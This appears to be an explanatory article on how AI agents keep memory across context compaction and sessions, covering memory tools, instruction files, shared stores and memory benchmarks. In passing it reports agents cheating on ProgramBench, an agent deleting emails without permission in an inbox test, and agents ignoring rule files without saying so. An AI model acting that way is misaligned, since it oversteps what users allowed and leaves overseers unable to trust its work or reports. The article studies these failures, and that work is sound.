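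*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on long programming and research jobs. It compared five methods: an ordinary summary by the model itself, a summary plus clearing old tool results, saving a full copy of the context to disk, removing reasoning before the summary, and having a smaller model write the summary. None of the other four beat the ordinary summary. Removing reasoning cut GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research, from 0.59 to 0.43, but didn't hurt Claude Opus 4.6. The PaperBench results cover only three research papers with two runs each, so they can rule out a large general benefit from the other methods better than a small one.

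It is surprising that the full copy on disk failed, because in principle it makes everything recoverable. But in these jobs, the agent could already see what remained to be done by rereading its unfinished program, which was also on disk. The summaries, however, increasingly left out the job's rules. On ProgramBench, where a model rebuilds a program from scratch, the first message contained three rules against cheating. Although the prompt asked for constraints to be kept, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

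Part of that rise may reflect the mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Opus 4.6. The GPT models compacted often, and if they produced most of the later summaries, that would raise the later averages. The missing rules don't explain the cheating that Salle and colleagues saw, because it began before the first compaction.

They then examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The next summary kept 81% of 269 user requirements. It lost 6.2% of those about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. This fits their explanation that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the work, and it can continue without remembering a prohibition.

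The gap between 81% and 17% has several likely causes. Wang and colleagues used mostly small or older open models, and put many of their instructions into long contexts made by joining separate conversations on similar topics. The coding sessions also contained many feature requirements, which summaries keep well. But the joined conversations don't explain the whole gap, since no method Wang and colleagues tried kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that occurred naturally in software tasks.

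The proposed remedy is to keep lasting instructions in a separate list. A small model reads each user message and copies any such instruction to the list, which the harness adds after every summary. This preserved between 90.3% and 95.1% of the inserted instructions. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that complied rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to at least 93.4%. Restoring instructions may work less well in real tasks. In the inbox test, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction.

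## How memory built from files works

An instruction that the harness restores after compaction still disappears when the session ends. To reach a later session, it must be saved outside the context window, such as in a memory file. One session writes to the file and a later one reads it, while the model's weights stay the same.

Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, built a system in which one model can write notes and a different model can use them. The second model took no part in the original conversations, so it depends on the notes.

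### The memory tool's six commands

Anthropic's memory tool, which works with Claude 4 and later models, gives the model a folder called `/memories` and six commands for using it. Anthropic recommends how the harness should respond to each command.

| Command | What the harness does | When it returns an error |
|---|---|---|
| `view` | Lists a folder, or returns all or part of a file with numbered lines | The path doesn't exist |
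| `create` | Makes a new file with the text supplied | The file already exists |
| `str_replace` | Replaces or deletes a passage | The passage is missing or appears more than once |
| `insert` | Adds text after a given line | The file has no such line |
| `delete` | Deletes a file, or a folder and everything in it | The path doesn't exist |
| `rename` | Renames or moves a file or folder | Something already has the new name |

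The harness carries out each request, as it does other tool calls, using storage that the developer controls. It can map `/memories` to a separate folder for each user, to entries in a database or to encrypted files. The model works the same way in every case because it receives only the returned text.

The harness also has to block requests for files outside the memory folder. In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above", so without a check, a request for `/memories/../passwords.txt` could open a file that the developer never meant to share.

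Developers have to decide what happens when the model tries to create a file that already exists. According to the tool description Claude receives, `create` can overwrite a file, but Anthropic's reference version returns an error. Anthropic accepts either choice. Returning an error protects the old note but requires another call to edit it. Overwriting is quicker, though a model that hasn't read the old note could erase something it needs.

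Anthropic's automatic instructions warn the model to assume interruption. They also tell it to view its memory folder before doing anything else and to record its progress as it works. The model checks the folder first because a new session may contain no other sign that notes exist. As a result, even a simple request, such as converting miles to kilometres, should begin with an extra tool call.

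That call returns the names and sizes of files, but not their contents. The model has to use the names to choose which files to open, so `york_wedding.md` is much more useful than `notes2.md`. The `view` command cuts off files longer than 16,000 characters (roughly 2,700 English words), and the model has to request the remaining lines separately.

### A note written in one session and revised in the next

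Suppose that on Monday, November 2, the woman arranging her relatives' trip to York asks about trains for Saturday, November 14. The model views `/memories` and finds it empty. It then searches the web and opens the railway's notice about engineering work. The direct train, normally due at 1:10 p.m., would arrive ten minutes after the wedding starts. The model calls `create` and saves this as `york_wedding.md`:

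```
# York wedding
Saturday, November 14, 2 p.m. Twelve people from London.
Book nothing until the user approves. (User, November 2)

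## Trains
Engineering work adds 60 minutes to Saturday trains.
Source: engineering notice on the railway's website.
Checked: November 2.
Direct train would arrive at 2:10 p.m. Too late.
Recommend the earlier train, arriving at noon. Not booked.
```

A week later, she starts a new session and asks whether the plan still works. The model views the folder and opens the file. Because the delay could have changed since November 2, it reopens the notice and finds that the work now adds only 30 minutes. It uses `str_replace` to revise the second half of the file:

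```
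## Trains
Engineering work adds 30 minutes to Saturday trains.
Source: engineering notice on the railway's website.
Checked: November 9. (Was 60 minutes on November 2.)
Direct train would arrive at 1:40 p.m. Only 20 minutes to spare.
Recommend the earlier train, arriving at 11:30 a.m. Not booked.
```

One change to the timetable affected the delay and both arrival times in the file. The harness replaces only the passage that the model specifies, so if the model had corrected only the delay, the file would have listed a 30-minute delay beside arrival times based on a 60-minute one. In the next session, the model would have had to work out which was correct.

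The passage must also appear only once in the file. If the model had tried to replace only "November 2", the harness would have returned an error because that date appears twice.

The memory tool doesn't require notes to include a date or a source. Without them, the model in the second session would have found a statement about a delay, with no indication of how old it was or which page to check. The model has no clock, so the harness has to supply the current date for the dates in notes to be reliable. It also helps to record that the approval rule came from the user, so that in a later session the model can distinguish it from something it read on a website.

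### Who writes the file

Claude Code keeps the user's instructions separate from the model's notes. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the user or a team writes CLAUDE.md, which might contain the command for running a project's tests. Claude writes its own notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory, in MEMORY.md and related files on particular topics. There it might record how it fixed a puzzling bug.

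A person who writes an instruction file knows what is in it, but has to notice what needs writing down. Anthropic suggests adding an instruction when Claude makes the same mistake twice, or when the user repeats a correction from the last session. Auto memory saves the user this work, but Claude then has to judge what a future session will need.

The choice of file also affects who benefits from a saved rule. If a user tells Claude to remember a rule, Claude saves it in auto memory unless the user asks to put it in CLAUDE.md. Auto memory stays on one computer, whereas a team can share CLAUDE.md along with the project's code. A programmer could therefore think they had set a rule for the team when it would apply only to their own sessions.

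Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a computer's command line, can keep memory in a file called GEMINI.md. Users write instructions there, and the tool described in Google's *Memory Tool (save_memory)* can add facts under a separate heading in the user's own copy. Google has since moved consumers to a successor called Antigravity. *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* gives June 18, 2026 as the date Gemini CLI stopped serving consumers, although developers with paid access can still use it.

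Gemini CLI also has an experimental feature that lets the model propose notes for the user to approve. Google's *Auto Memory* describes a background agent that reads past sessions with at least ten user messages once they have been idle for three hours. The agent drafts changes to the memory files and puts them in an inbox, and the changes take effect only if the user accepts them. Users can catch bad notes this way only if they read the drafts carefully.

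A model may not follow a written rule, whoever wrote it. OpenAI's *Memories* advises users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to keep rules that must always apply in an instruction file or the project's documentation, rather than only in the agent's memories. Anthropic warns that Claude may not follow everything in CLAUDE.md, and recommends using a hook to block any action that must never happen. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, whatever the model decides. For the woman's trip, writing "book nothing until the user approves" in a file only makes a request of the model, but the harness could enforce the rule by blocking the booking tool until she approves.

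### Loaded whole or opened on demand

A harness can put a file in the context at the start of each session, or leave it in storage until the model requests it or the task requires it. Many systems do both.

| Memory | Usual writer | Loaded at the start | Loaded later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | User or team | Whole file | Files in subfolders, when Claude reads files there |
| MEMORY.md | Claude | First 200 lines or 25 KB, whichever comes first | Separate topic files, when Claude opens them |
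| GEMINI.md | User, with facts saved by the model | The user's own file and those for the workspace | Files in other folders, when a tool opens something there |
| Memory tool's folder | Model | Instruction to check the folder | Any file the model opens |

Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files* describes the rules for GEMINI.md. Gemini CLI sends the files it has loaded with every prompt.

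Loading a file at the start ensures that the model receives its contents, but uses tokens even when the contents are irrelevant. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, which describes a newer service for long-running agents, equates 100 kB of text with about 25,000 tokens. At that rate, the 25 KB limit for MEMORY.md is about 6,250 tokens, or 0.6% of a million-token window and 3% of a 200,000-token window.

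Much larger memories don't fit in the context window. The same service allows 2,000 files of up to 100 kB in each store, so a full store would hold about 50 million tokens, 50 times the capacity of a million-token window.

Claude Code uses MEMORY.md as an index and keeps details in topic files. The model has to recognise when it needs a topic file and open it with a tool call. Claude Code also doesn't automatically load anything after line 200 of MEMORY.md. CLAUDE.md has no such limit, but Anthropic recommends keeping it under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less reliably. Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md after compaction, so rules in that file survive even if the summary omits them.

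A file's name can determine whether the model sees it. In mid-2026, Claude Code read CLAUDE.md but not AGENTS.md, a similar file that many other agents use. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on nine tasks that each depended on one rule, running each task four times. The agent obeyed the rules in 32 of 36 runs when they were in CLAUDE.md, but in only 14 when the researchers renamed the file AGENTS.md. Eight of those 14 runs were on two tasks where a model in another harness had complied without seeing the rules, so the agent may have done the same.

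A project can easily fix this problem by keeping its rules in AGENTS.md and adding a CLAUDE.md that imports them with a single line. But someone has to know the problem exists, and an agent that ignores a file may not report doing so.

The available tools also limit the choice. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Claude Code was not among them because Anthropic doesn't publish its source code. Every agent that let the model act independently could read, search, edit and execute code. An agent with those abilities can manage a folder of notes without a special memory tool.

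Aider, another of the 13, gave the model no tools to call and let the user decide which files the model saw, so the model couldn't open a memory file itself. Zhang and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model eight of the tasks in Aider. The model complied in 4 of 32 runs without the rules and in 20 of 32 when Aider loaded them. The runs are few, but they suggest that the harness may be the reason a model fails to follow a rule.

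Tools differ in how they handle conflicts between the files they load. According to the AGENTS.md website, the file closest to the code takes precedence, and a user's direct request overrides every file. Claude Code instead joins the files it finds, with the most specific last, and Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. Declaring one rule more important may not help. One *Memorix* task depended on a rule with the highest stated priority, and the agents broke it in every run.

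### Free text or a fixed structure

An AGENTS.md file is ordinary text with optional headings and no required fields. According to the format's website, more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, suggests telling the agent where to find relevant code, which commands to run, which files need special handling, and what must be true before a change is complete. The memory tool puts equally few limits on what the model writes.

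Free text can hold exceptions and half-finished thoughts that don't fit in a form. "She prefers the noon train, but her uncle can't leave before ten" is easy to write as a sentence but awkward to split into fields. However, ordinary software can't easily check such notes for missing sources or search them for everything that happened in November.

Fu and colleagues combine free text with a small amount of structure in their system, SoMem. It has an archive of original conversations, a set of topic documents that the model writes, and a short file called Core for frequently needed facts. At each update, new records *x*ₜ go into the archive, and the model revises the documents:

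*S*ₜ = Append(*S*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

(*T*ₜ, *C*ₜ) = Organize(*S*ₜ, *T*ₜ₋₁, *C*ₜ₋₁)

Here *S* is the archive, *T* is the set of topic documents and *C* is Core, which the system puts in the context for every question. The archive only grows, but the model can split, merge and rewrite the topic documents. A statement in a topic document can have a footnote with the date of the event and links to the original records. In one example, a document records that someone joined company A in May and moved to company B in August, with a separate date and source for each event.

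Ordinary software checks each revision before accepting it. If the model has altered the archive or added a broken link, the software rejects the revision and keeps the previous version. Because the dates follow a fixed format, the software can also build a timeline from the documents without another summary from the model. But these checks can't show whether the model understood the source. A note that turned "might move to B" into "moved to B" could still have a valid date and a working link.

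### Events and general lessons

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, which covers particular events, from semantic memory, which covers general knowledge. Agent developers have borrowed both terms. In the York example, an episodic note would record that the notice gave a 60-minute delay on November 2. A semantic note would contain the general advice to check for engineering work before recommending a weekend train. The agent could use that advice for other trips, but couldn't work out from it when the woman's train arrives.

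In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents separate files for episodic and semantic memory. EPISODIC_MEMORY.jsonl held a detailed log of events, and SEMANTIC_MEMORY.md held knowledge, beliefs and techniques. The researchers left thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for thirty hours, with no assigned task. Every hour, the harness cleared each agent's context and restored the island to its original state, so only the agent's files carried over.

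One agent wrote down a ten-step route up the island's tallest feature, with coordinates and the direction of approach. It also recorded that blocks go higher when thrown in mid-jump, and included a table of heights at different speeds. A later session could use either note without repeating the experiments.

General lessons can also omit the conditions that made them true. The same agent recorded that placing a rock on the island was impossible, but later succeeded from a greater height. The general statement gave it no reason to try again, while a detailed entry in the event log could have helped it notice in a later session that the earlier attempts covered only certain heights.

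Keeping only events would solve this problem, but each session would have to read a growing log and draw the same lessons again. In the island experiment, both files grew at a fairly steady rate, and the agents rarely deleted anything.

SoMem's topic documents resemble semantic memory, although they also include individual events, and its archive resembles episodic memory. Fu and colleagues removed each in turn and tested the system on questions about long conversations. Accuracy fell both times, but it fell further without the archive. This supports keeping the original records behind a lesson, at least when later questions are about details. The test didn't measure how much an agent needs those records when it reuses a technique.

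Coding agents also differ in how they record their work. Rombaut names state management as one of the areas where designs vary most. Options include a simple list of messages and a persistent store of events. Software can use the stored events to reconstruct what happened in order, even after the harness has shortened the model's view of the conversation.

### One agent or many sharing a store

The York notes serve one person, so a private folder is enough. A company might want many agents to use the same product information while keeping each customer's preferences separate. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes how an organisation can give its agents a shared read-only store and give each user a store that agents can read and write. Each session can have up to eight stores, which appear to the agent as ordinary folders.

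Anthropic enforces read-only access in the file system, so the agent's attempts to write there fail. This protection is stronger than a note telling the agent not to edit the file.

Agents that share a writable store can accidentally erase each other's changes if they edit the same file at the same time. Suppose one agent is arranging hotels for the York trip and another is arranging trains, and both read the same file. The hotel agent adds a hotel's address and saves the file. The train agent, still working from the older copy, adds a departure time and saves the whole file, which erases the hotel's address.

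Anthropic's programming interface offers a check on edits that uses a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Any change to the text should produce a different hash. The train agent's software would send its edit with the hash of the version it had read. The hotel agent's change would have altered the stored hash, so the hashes would not match and the service would reject the edit. The train agent's software would then read the new version and add the departure time to it.

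The check prevents accidental overwriting, but it can't resolve a disagreement. If the two agents recorded different times for the wedding, one could read the other's version, replace it with its own and pass the check. An error in a shared store can also affect every agent that reads it.

### From MemGPT to folders of notes

MemGPT, a system that Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, established much of this approach. They compared a language model to a computer whose operating system moves data between a small working memory and a large disk, so that programs can use more data than fits in working memory. MemGPT similarly divided information between the model's context window and storage outside it.

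The model itself requested the moves by calling functions, which let it save a fact, search earlier messages or edit a small block of text that stayed in its context. As the window filled, the software warned the model so it could save important information before older messages dropped out. Anthropic's instruction to assume interruption serves a similar purpose, and SoMem's Core resembles MemGPT's permanent block.

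Current systems have replaced many of MemGPT's specialised functions with ordinary file operations. Anthropic, which is promoting its own product, claims that agents use memory most effectively when it builds on tools they already use. The claim fits the result from *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, where a model trained with ordinary file commands did better than models with special memory tools.

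Files also differ from the vector databases that many memory systems use. A vector database represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called a vector, that captures something of its meaning. To answer a question, the software turns the question into a vector too and retrieves the notes whose vectors are most similar. A common measure is

similarity(*q*, *n*) = (*q* · *n*) / (|*q*| |*n*|)

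where *q* is the question's vector and *n* is the note's. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real vectors often contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three, which measure how much a text concerns travel, celebrations and food. The question "Which train should I book for the wedding?" might have the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0).

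| Note | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding in York, Saturday, 2 p.m. | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Prefers a window seat on trains | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Allergic to nuts | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

Software that retrieved the top two notes would find the wedding details and the seat preference but leave out the allergy. It could find the wedding even if the woman wrote "my cousin's ceremony", because the comparison doesn't depend on shared words. This helps in a large collection. Listing the names of 2,000 files at 15 tokens each would take 30,000 tokens, and the model would still have to guess which files to open.

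But similarity is a poor guide to some kinds of relevance. "Book nothing until the user approves" applies to the train question, but its meaning has little to do with trains or weddings, so it might rank below the seat preference. Old and new versions of a fact can also have nearly identical vectors, so a search could return one note giving a 60-minute delay and another giving a 30-minute delay unless the system had updated or removed the older note.

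Zhang and colleagues argue that retrieval by similarity suits chat, where each question may be about something new, better than work on a lasting project, where most tasks need the same material. They tested three existing memory systems on 48 software tasks that drew on 19 shared histories. With the best system, 79% of the shared material reached every related task at the first attempt. With the other two, the figures were 63% and 58%. They were presenting an alternative, which selects a project's material once and delivers it as files, so independent tests would be useful. The problem they describe is still plausible, because two tasks can need the same rule and have nothing else in common.

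A system can combine files with search. SoMem stores its notes as documents and lets the model search them by meaning or by matching words, then open the documents it finds. The files determine how the system stores and revises information, and the search helps the model find the right passage.

### Software projects that span several sessions

Large programming jobs often take more than one session. In the long jobs that Salle and colleagues studied, an agent could see much of what remained to be done by rereading its unfinished program. But code may not show which features the user wants next, or why the agent rejected a design in an earlier session. Anthropic recommends using the first session to set up memory files for this information before substantial work begins.

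Those files include a progress log, which records what each session did and what should happen next, and a feature checklist, which lists everything the finished program must do. Anthropic also recommends recording where to find any script that starts the project, so that later sessions don't have to work this out again.

Suppose an agent is building a small website for the wedding guests. After three sessions, its progress log might read:

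```
To start the website, run start.sh.

Session 1: Set up the project and wrote the checklist.
Session 2: Built the guest list. Added a guest in a browser,
           reloaded the page, and the name was still there.
Session 3: Wrote the page for choosing a train. Not tested.

Next: Test the train page in a browser.
```

The feature checklist would be shorter:

```
[x] Guests can add their names.
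[ ] Guests can choose a train.
[ ] Guests receive a reminder by email.
```

In the fourth session, the model first reads both files. It starts the website, chooses a train as a guest would, and finds that the choice disappears when the page reloads. It fixes the bug, repeats the test and only then ticks the second box. Before the session ends, it adds the bug and the fix to the log and lists the email reminder as the next task.

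Anthropic advises agents to work on one feature at a time and to mark it complete only after testing it from start to finish. If the agent had marked the train page complete in the third session without testing it, it would probably have gone straight to the email reminder in the fourth, and the fault might have gone unnoticed until a guest lost a booking.

A session may stop without warning before the agent makes its end-of-session update. If the fourth session had fixed the page and then lost its context before updating the files, the agent would have repeated the test in the fifth session and perhaps searched for a fault that no longer existed. Recording progress during the work reduces this risk, because an interrupted agent then loses track only of what it has done since its last note.

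## Whether saved notes help later work, and how they go wrong

In May 2025, Anthropic presented Claude Opus 4's Pokémon "Navigation Guide" as an example of better memory. Anthropic showed some of the notes but gave no score for the game.

Commenters on an internet forum pointed out that Opus 4 had reportedly earned three of the eight gym badges in Pokémon Red, no more than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A reporter relayed the figure from the Anthropic employee who ran a public broadcast of Claude playing. The lack of further progress was surprising if Opus 4's notes were so much better.

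The two models are hard to compare because the harness changed between them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could create any number of memory files, which usually hurt its performance, while Opus 4 kept a single file that it hadn't created itself. Some of the improvement in note-keeping may therefore have come from the harness. One commenter suspected that the main obstacle was the models' poor reading of the game's pixel art, which better notes wouldn't fix. A proper test would change only the notes and keep the model, harness and game the same. Anthropic didn't do this when it later evaluated its memory tool either, because it never scored the tool on its own.

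### Testing notes by deleting them

Cloos and colleagues ran such a test on their simulated island. The thirteen Opus 4.7 agents that had spent thirty hours there each got a fresh copy of the island and one hour to work towards a goal. Thirteen other agents, with the same model and harness but blank memory files, got the same goals.

| Measure | Blank files | Thirty hours of notes |
|---|---|---|
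| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 2 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Most five-block towers by one agent | 6 | 16 |
| Average number of objects placed on the island's highest point | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto that point | More than half | 3 of 13 |

On a fourth goal, building the tallest possible tower, the two groups did about equally well.

The researchers then deleted every mention of one technique or belief from an agent's files and ran the edited agent five times on each goal. The island starts with twelve blocks, enough for two five-block towers, but throwing a rock hard enough produces more. Without its notes on this technique, one agent built an average of two towers instead of six, while its results on the other goals didn't change. Another agent had recorded that blocks go higher when thrown in mid-jump. Without that note, it took 19 minutes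 instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point.

Some notes made agents perform worse. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than those of any agent with blank files. One weak builder had recorded that stacking blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. After the researchers deleted this false note, the agent built significantly taller towers.

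This is strong evidence that the files themselves carried both the skills and the mistakes, although the researchers edited the files of only three agents, which they had selected. The agents also worked on the same island where they had taken their notes. Notes may help less when later tasks differ more from earlier ones.

Companies also report gains on practical work. Snowflake's *ArcticMem* (2026), a post about the memory system in the company's coding agent, reports that the agent's score rose from 47% to 73% on seven internal tasks. Five tasks improved, one from 33% to 87%, and the other two stayed level or got slightly worse. Snowflake sells the agent and chose the tasks. In one example, the agent had to find out why a program reported the wrong revenue, and it retrieved a note describing the program's exact mistake. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how much memory would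 help on another company's projects.

### What memory benchmarks measure

Most published memory scores come from a different kind of test, in which the system reads a long history of conversations and then answers questions about it. In the York example, one question might be "What time is the wedding?"

LoCoMo, one of the most common benchmarks, has questions that require one fact, several facts combined, the timing of an event, or an inference from the conversation. LongMemEval also covers preferences, facts that have changed, and things the assistant said. BEAM, a newer test, adds contradictions, standing instructions, and the order of events.

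Fu and colleagues tested SoMem, their system in which the model organises its own notes, on all three. In the main comparison, GPT-6 Luna wrote and read the notes for every memory system. They also gave the same model the whole history in its context, without notes.

| Benchmark | Questions | Whole history | Best other memory system | SoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 1,540 | 84.22 | 86.30 | 88.96 |
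| LongMemEval-S | 500 | 65.80 | 74.50 | 76.50 |
| BEAM-100K | 400 | 50.92 | 50.51 | 54.02 |

SoMem beat the best alternative by only 2 to 3 points. Its advantage over reading the whole history was largest on LongMemEval, at 10.7 points. But on the LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, SoMem scored 77.56, compared with 92.31 for reading the whole history. SoMem's score on those questions rose to 91.03 when DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote and read the notes, so the weakness depended at least partly on the model. SoMem also did poorly on BEAM questions the history didn't answer, scoring 23.75 compared with 32.50 for reading the whole history.

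Removing the archive of original conversations lowered SoMem's LoCoMo score from 88.96 to 80.32, and removing the topic documents lowered it to 86.04. Removing Core, the short file for lasting preferences and instructions, did not change the score. LoCoMo has no category of questions about such instructions, so a system could forget one like "book nothing until the user approves" without scoring lower.

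GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and the researchers didn't systematically check its grades against human judgement. They ran each removal test once. The 8.6-point loss from removing the archive is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences between systems are less certain.

### Remembering a fact and acting on it

An assistant may repeat a fact when asked but ignore it when it matters. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested recall and use separately on the same 1,000 preferences from 50 invented users.

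One user has a pollen allergy. In the "Know" test, the user asks, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the "Act" test, the user asks for a location and a packing list for a spring picnic, without mentioning the allergy. GPT-5 compares the response with one from the same model without memory, and the system passes if its response accounts for the allergy better. The tests run in separate sessions, so the model doesn't see one question when it answers the other.

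The researchers made three versions of each earlier conversation. The user could state the preference directly, mention it in passing (for example, in an email that the assistant was polishing), or only imply it through related questions. With 16 systems, they then measured

utilisation rate = preferences that passed both tests / preferences that passed the Know test

When users stated their preferences directly, GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of them but acted on only 37.9% of those it recalled. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% and acted on 71.9% of those. Averaged over all three versions, the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled.

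These models had the whole history in their context. With that history, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, used only 16.3% of remembered preferences, compared with 54.6% when it used Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations. A short note can therefore influence a response more than the transcript it came from. Use was lowest for health and medical preferences, including allergies, where a failure to act can do the most damage.

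Feng and colleagues examined 722 cases in which the Mem0 system recalled a preference but didn't act on it. They first added the original conversation to the model's context. If the model then passed, they blamed retrieval. If it failed, they gave it the preference in plain words, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If it then passed, they concluded that it hadn't understood the conversation, and if it failed again, that it hadn't applied a fact it clearly had.

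| How the user revealed the preference | Retrieval (%) | Comprehension (%) | Application (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 48.7 | 34.8 | 16.5 |
| Mentioned in passing | 11.3 | 69.6 | 19.0 |
| Implied | 24.9 | 60.9 | 14.2 |

Retrieval caused nearly half of the failures for directly stated preferences. A request to plan a picnic has little in common with a note about hay fever, so a search by similarity can miss the note. For preferences that users only mentioned or implied, the model more often had the right conversation but failed to connect it to the request.

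All the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, and stronger models would probably understand and apply more of the preferences. But each preference appeared in just one passage, with little competing evidence, so retrieval was easier than it would be across years of real conversations. The scoring may also miss some good responses. If the model without memory happened to suggest an indoor picnic, a similar suggestion from the model with memory might earn no credit.

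### Mistakes that a model saves itself

Acting on a note helps only if the note is right, and a model can save a bad one without anyone planting a falsehood. Suppose the assistant arranging the York trip leaves these notes for later sessions:

| Error | What the notes contain | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference | "The user uses a wheelchair." | She asked for step-free access for her uncle. |
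| Lost date and source | "Trains take an extra hour." | The model read this on November 2 in a notice about one Saturday. |
| Rule too general | "Never book direct trains to York." | One direct train would have arrived too late for the wedding. |
| Contradiction | One file lists twelve travellers and another lists eleven. | A cousin dropped out, and the model updated only one file. |
| Outdated fact | "The delay is 60 minutes." | The railway later cut it to 30 minutes. |

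A model in a later session may have no reason to doubt these notes. A link to the source would let the model check a note, but only if it opens the link. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave models six memories and limited how much they could check sources. One memory contained a restriction that a newer record had withdrawn. The models often relied on the old restriction without checking it, but rules for choosing which memories to check could restore accurate decisions.

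Mistakes can also build up when a model keeps rewriting its notes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, models drew general lessons from completed tasks and revised them as more tasks arrived. GPT-5.4 first solved 19 ARC-AGI puzzles without memory. Each puzzle requires working out a rule from examples. The model then went through the same puzzles repeatedly, with the correct solutions available, and revised its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of them.

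When the model wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it continued to solve every puzzle, which points to the repeated rewriting as the cause. A larger version of the test had 33 puzzles and ten runs. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting. (The paper's abstract states that GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of its original puzzles, but the main text gives 54% as its accuracy.)

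The researchers identified several causes. The model sometimes combined tasks that had little in common, or fitted its lessons too closely to a narrow set of examples. It also left out the conditions under which a lesson was true, writing, for example, "Never book direct trains to York."

Newer models that could inspect, revise and delete their own notes improved at first and then got worse:

| Model | No memory (%) | Peak with memory (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
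|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above its score without memory, although the paper describes every model as falling to or below that score. The peak is the best of several measurements, so chance probably makes the later decline look steeper than it was. Still, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both finished 10 points below their scores without memory.

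Keeping the original records worked better than always turning them into lessons. Agents that could choose between keeping records and writing lessons mostly kept the records, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons every time. Agents that could only keep or delete records did just as well as those that could choose. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of tasks without memory and 73% with logs of earlier attempts. Three systems that turned those attempts into lessons scored between 65% and 68%, although one of them reached 76% when it had correct solutions to learn from.

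SoMem performed worse without its archive, which supports the same remedy. An agent with a long history will still need some lessons or summaries. The results suggest that it should write these occasionally, drawing on many records at once, and keep the records so that it can check the lessons and summaries against them.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on memory, also concludes that unmanaged memory can be worse than none. It attributes the harm to how much the agent has written rather than to any single bad entry, but in the island experiment, deleting one false belief was enough to improve an agent's results. The survey takes its most striking evidence from the rewriting experiments above, so it adds little independent support.

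### Three ways to handle an outdated fact

When the railway cut the delay on the York trains, the assistant could have appended the new figure, overwritten the old one, or retired the old one to an archive:

```
APPEND
Delay: 60 minutes. Checked November 2.
Delay: 30 minutes. Checked November 9.

OVERWRITE
Delay: 30 minutes. Checked November 9.

RETIRE
Delay: 30 minutes. Checked November 9.
  Archive, not loaded by default:
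  Delay: 60 minutes. Checked November 2. Replaced November 9.
```

If the model appends the new figure, it can choose the later one when it sees both lines and their dates. But a search might return only the older line, from November 2, and if the model trusts it, the woman gets the wrong arrival times. With no notes, the model would have had to open the current notice and would have found the right figure. Overwriting the old line removes this risk but leaves no record of the change. Moving the old line to an archive also removes the risk from ordinary searches, and the model can still check the archive if the woman asks why the plan changed or the railway restores the longer delay.

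Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, express the cost of appending with two probabilities. If ξ is the chance that the agent retrieves the old fact and η is the chance that it then follows it, the old fact adds at least ξη to the error rate. Suppose the agent retrieves the old delay 80% of the time and follows it half the time. The extra error is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

If the agent's other notes improve its accuracy by less than 0.4, it would do better with no memory at all.

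Zhou and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a simple program, rather than a language model, chose a tool for each task. In each of 50 runs, the program worked through 160 tasks in four phases of 40, and the tool that worked could change without warning. In the phase called full reversal, the choice stored in memory was wrong. The researchers then repeated the test with real data files and software tools, tested changes in users' preferences, and had DeepSeek V4 Flash answer questions about facts that later statements had replaced.

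| Policy | Tools, simulated | Tools, real files | Changed preferences | Replaced facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 | 0.837 | not given |
| Append | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.138 | 0.583 |
| Overwrite | 0.210 | 0.203 | not given | 0.890 |
| Retire | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.872 | 0.890 |

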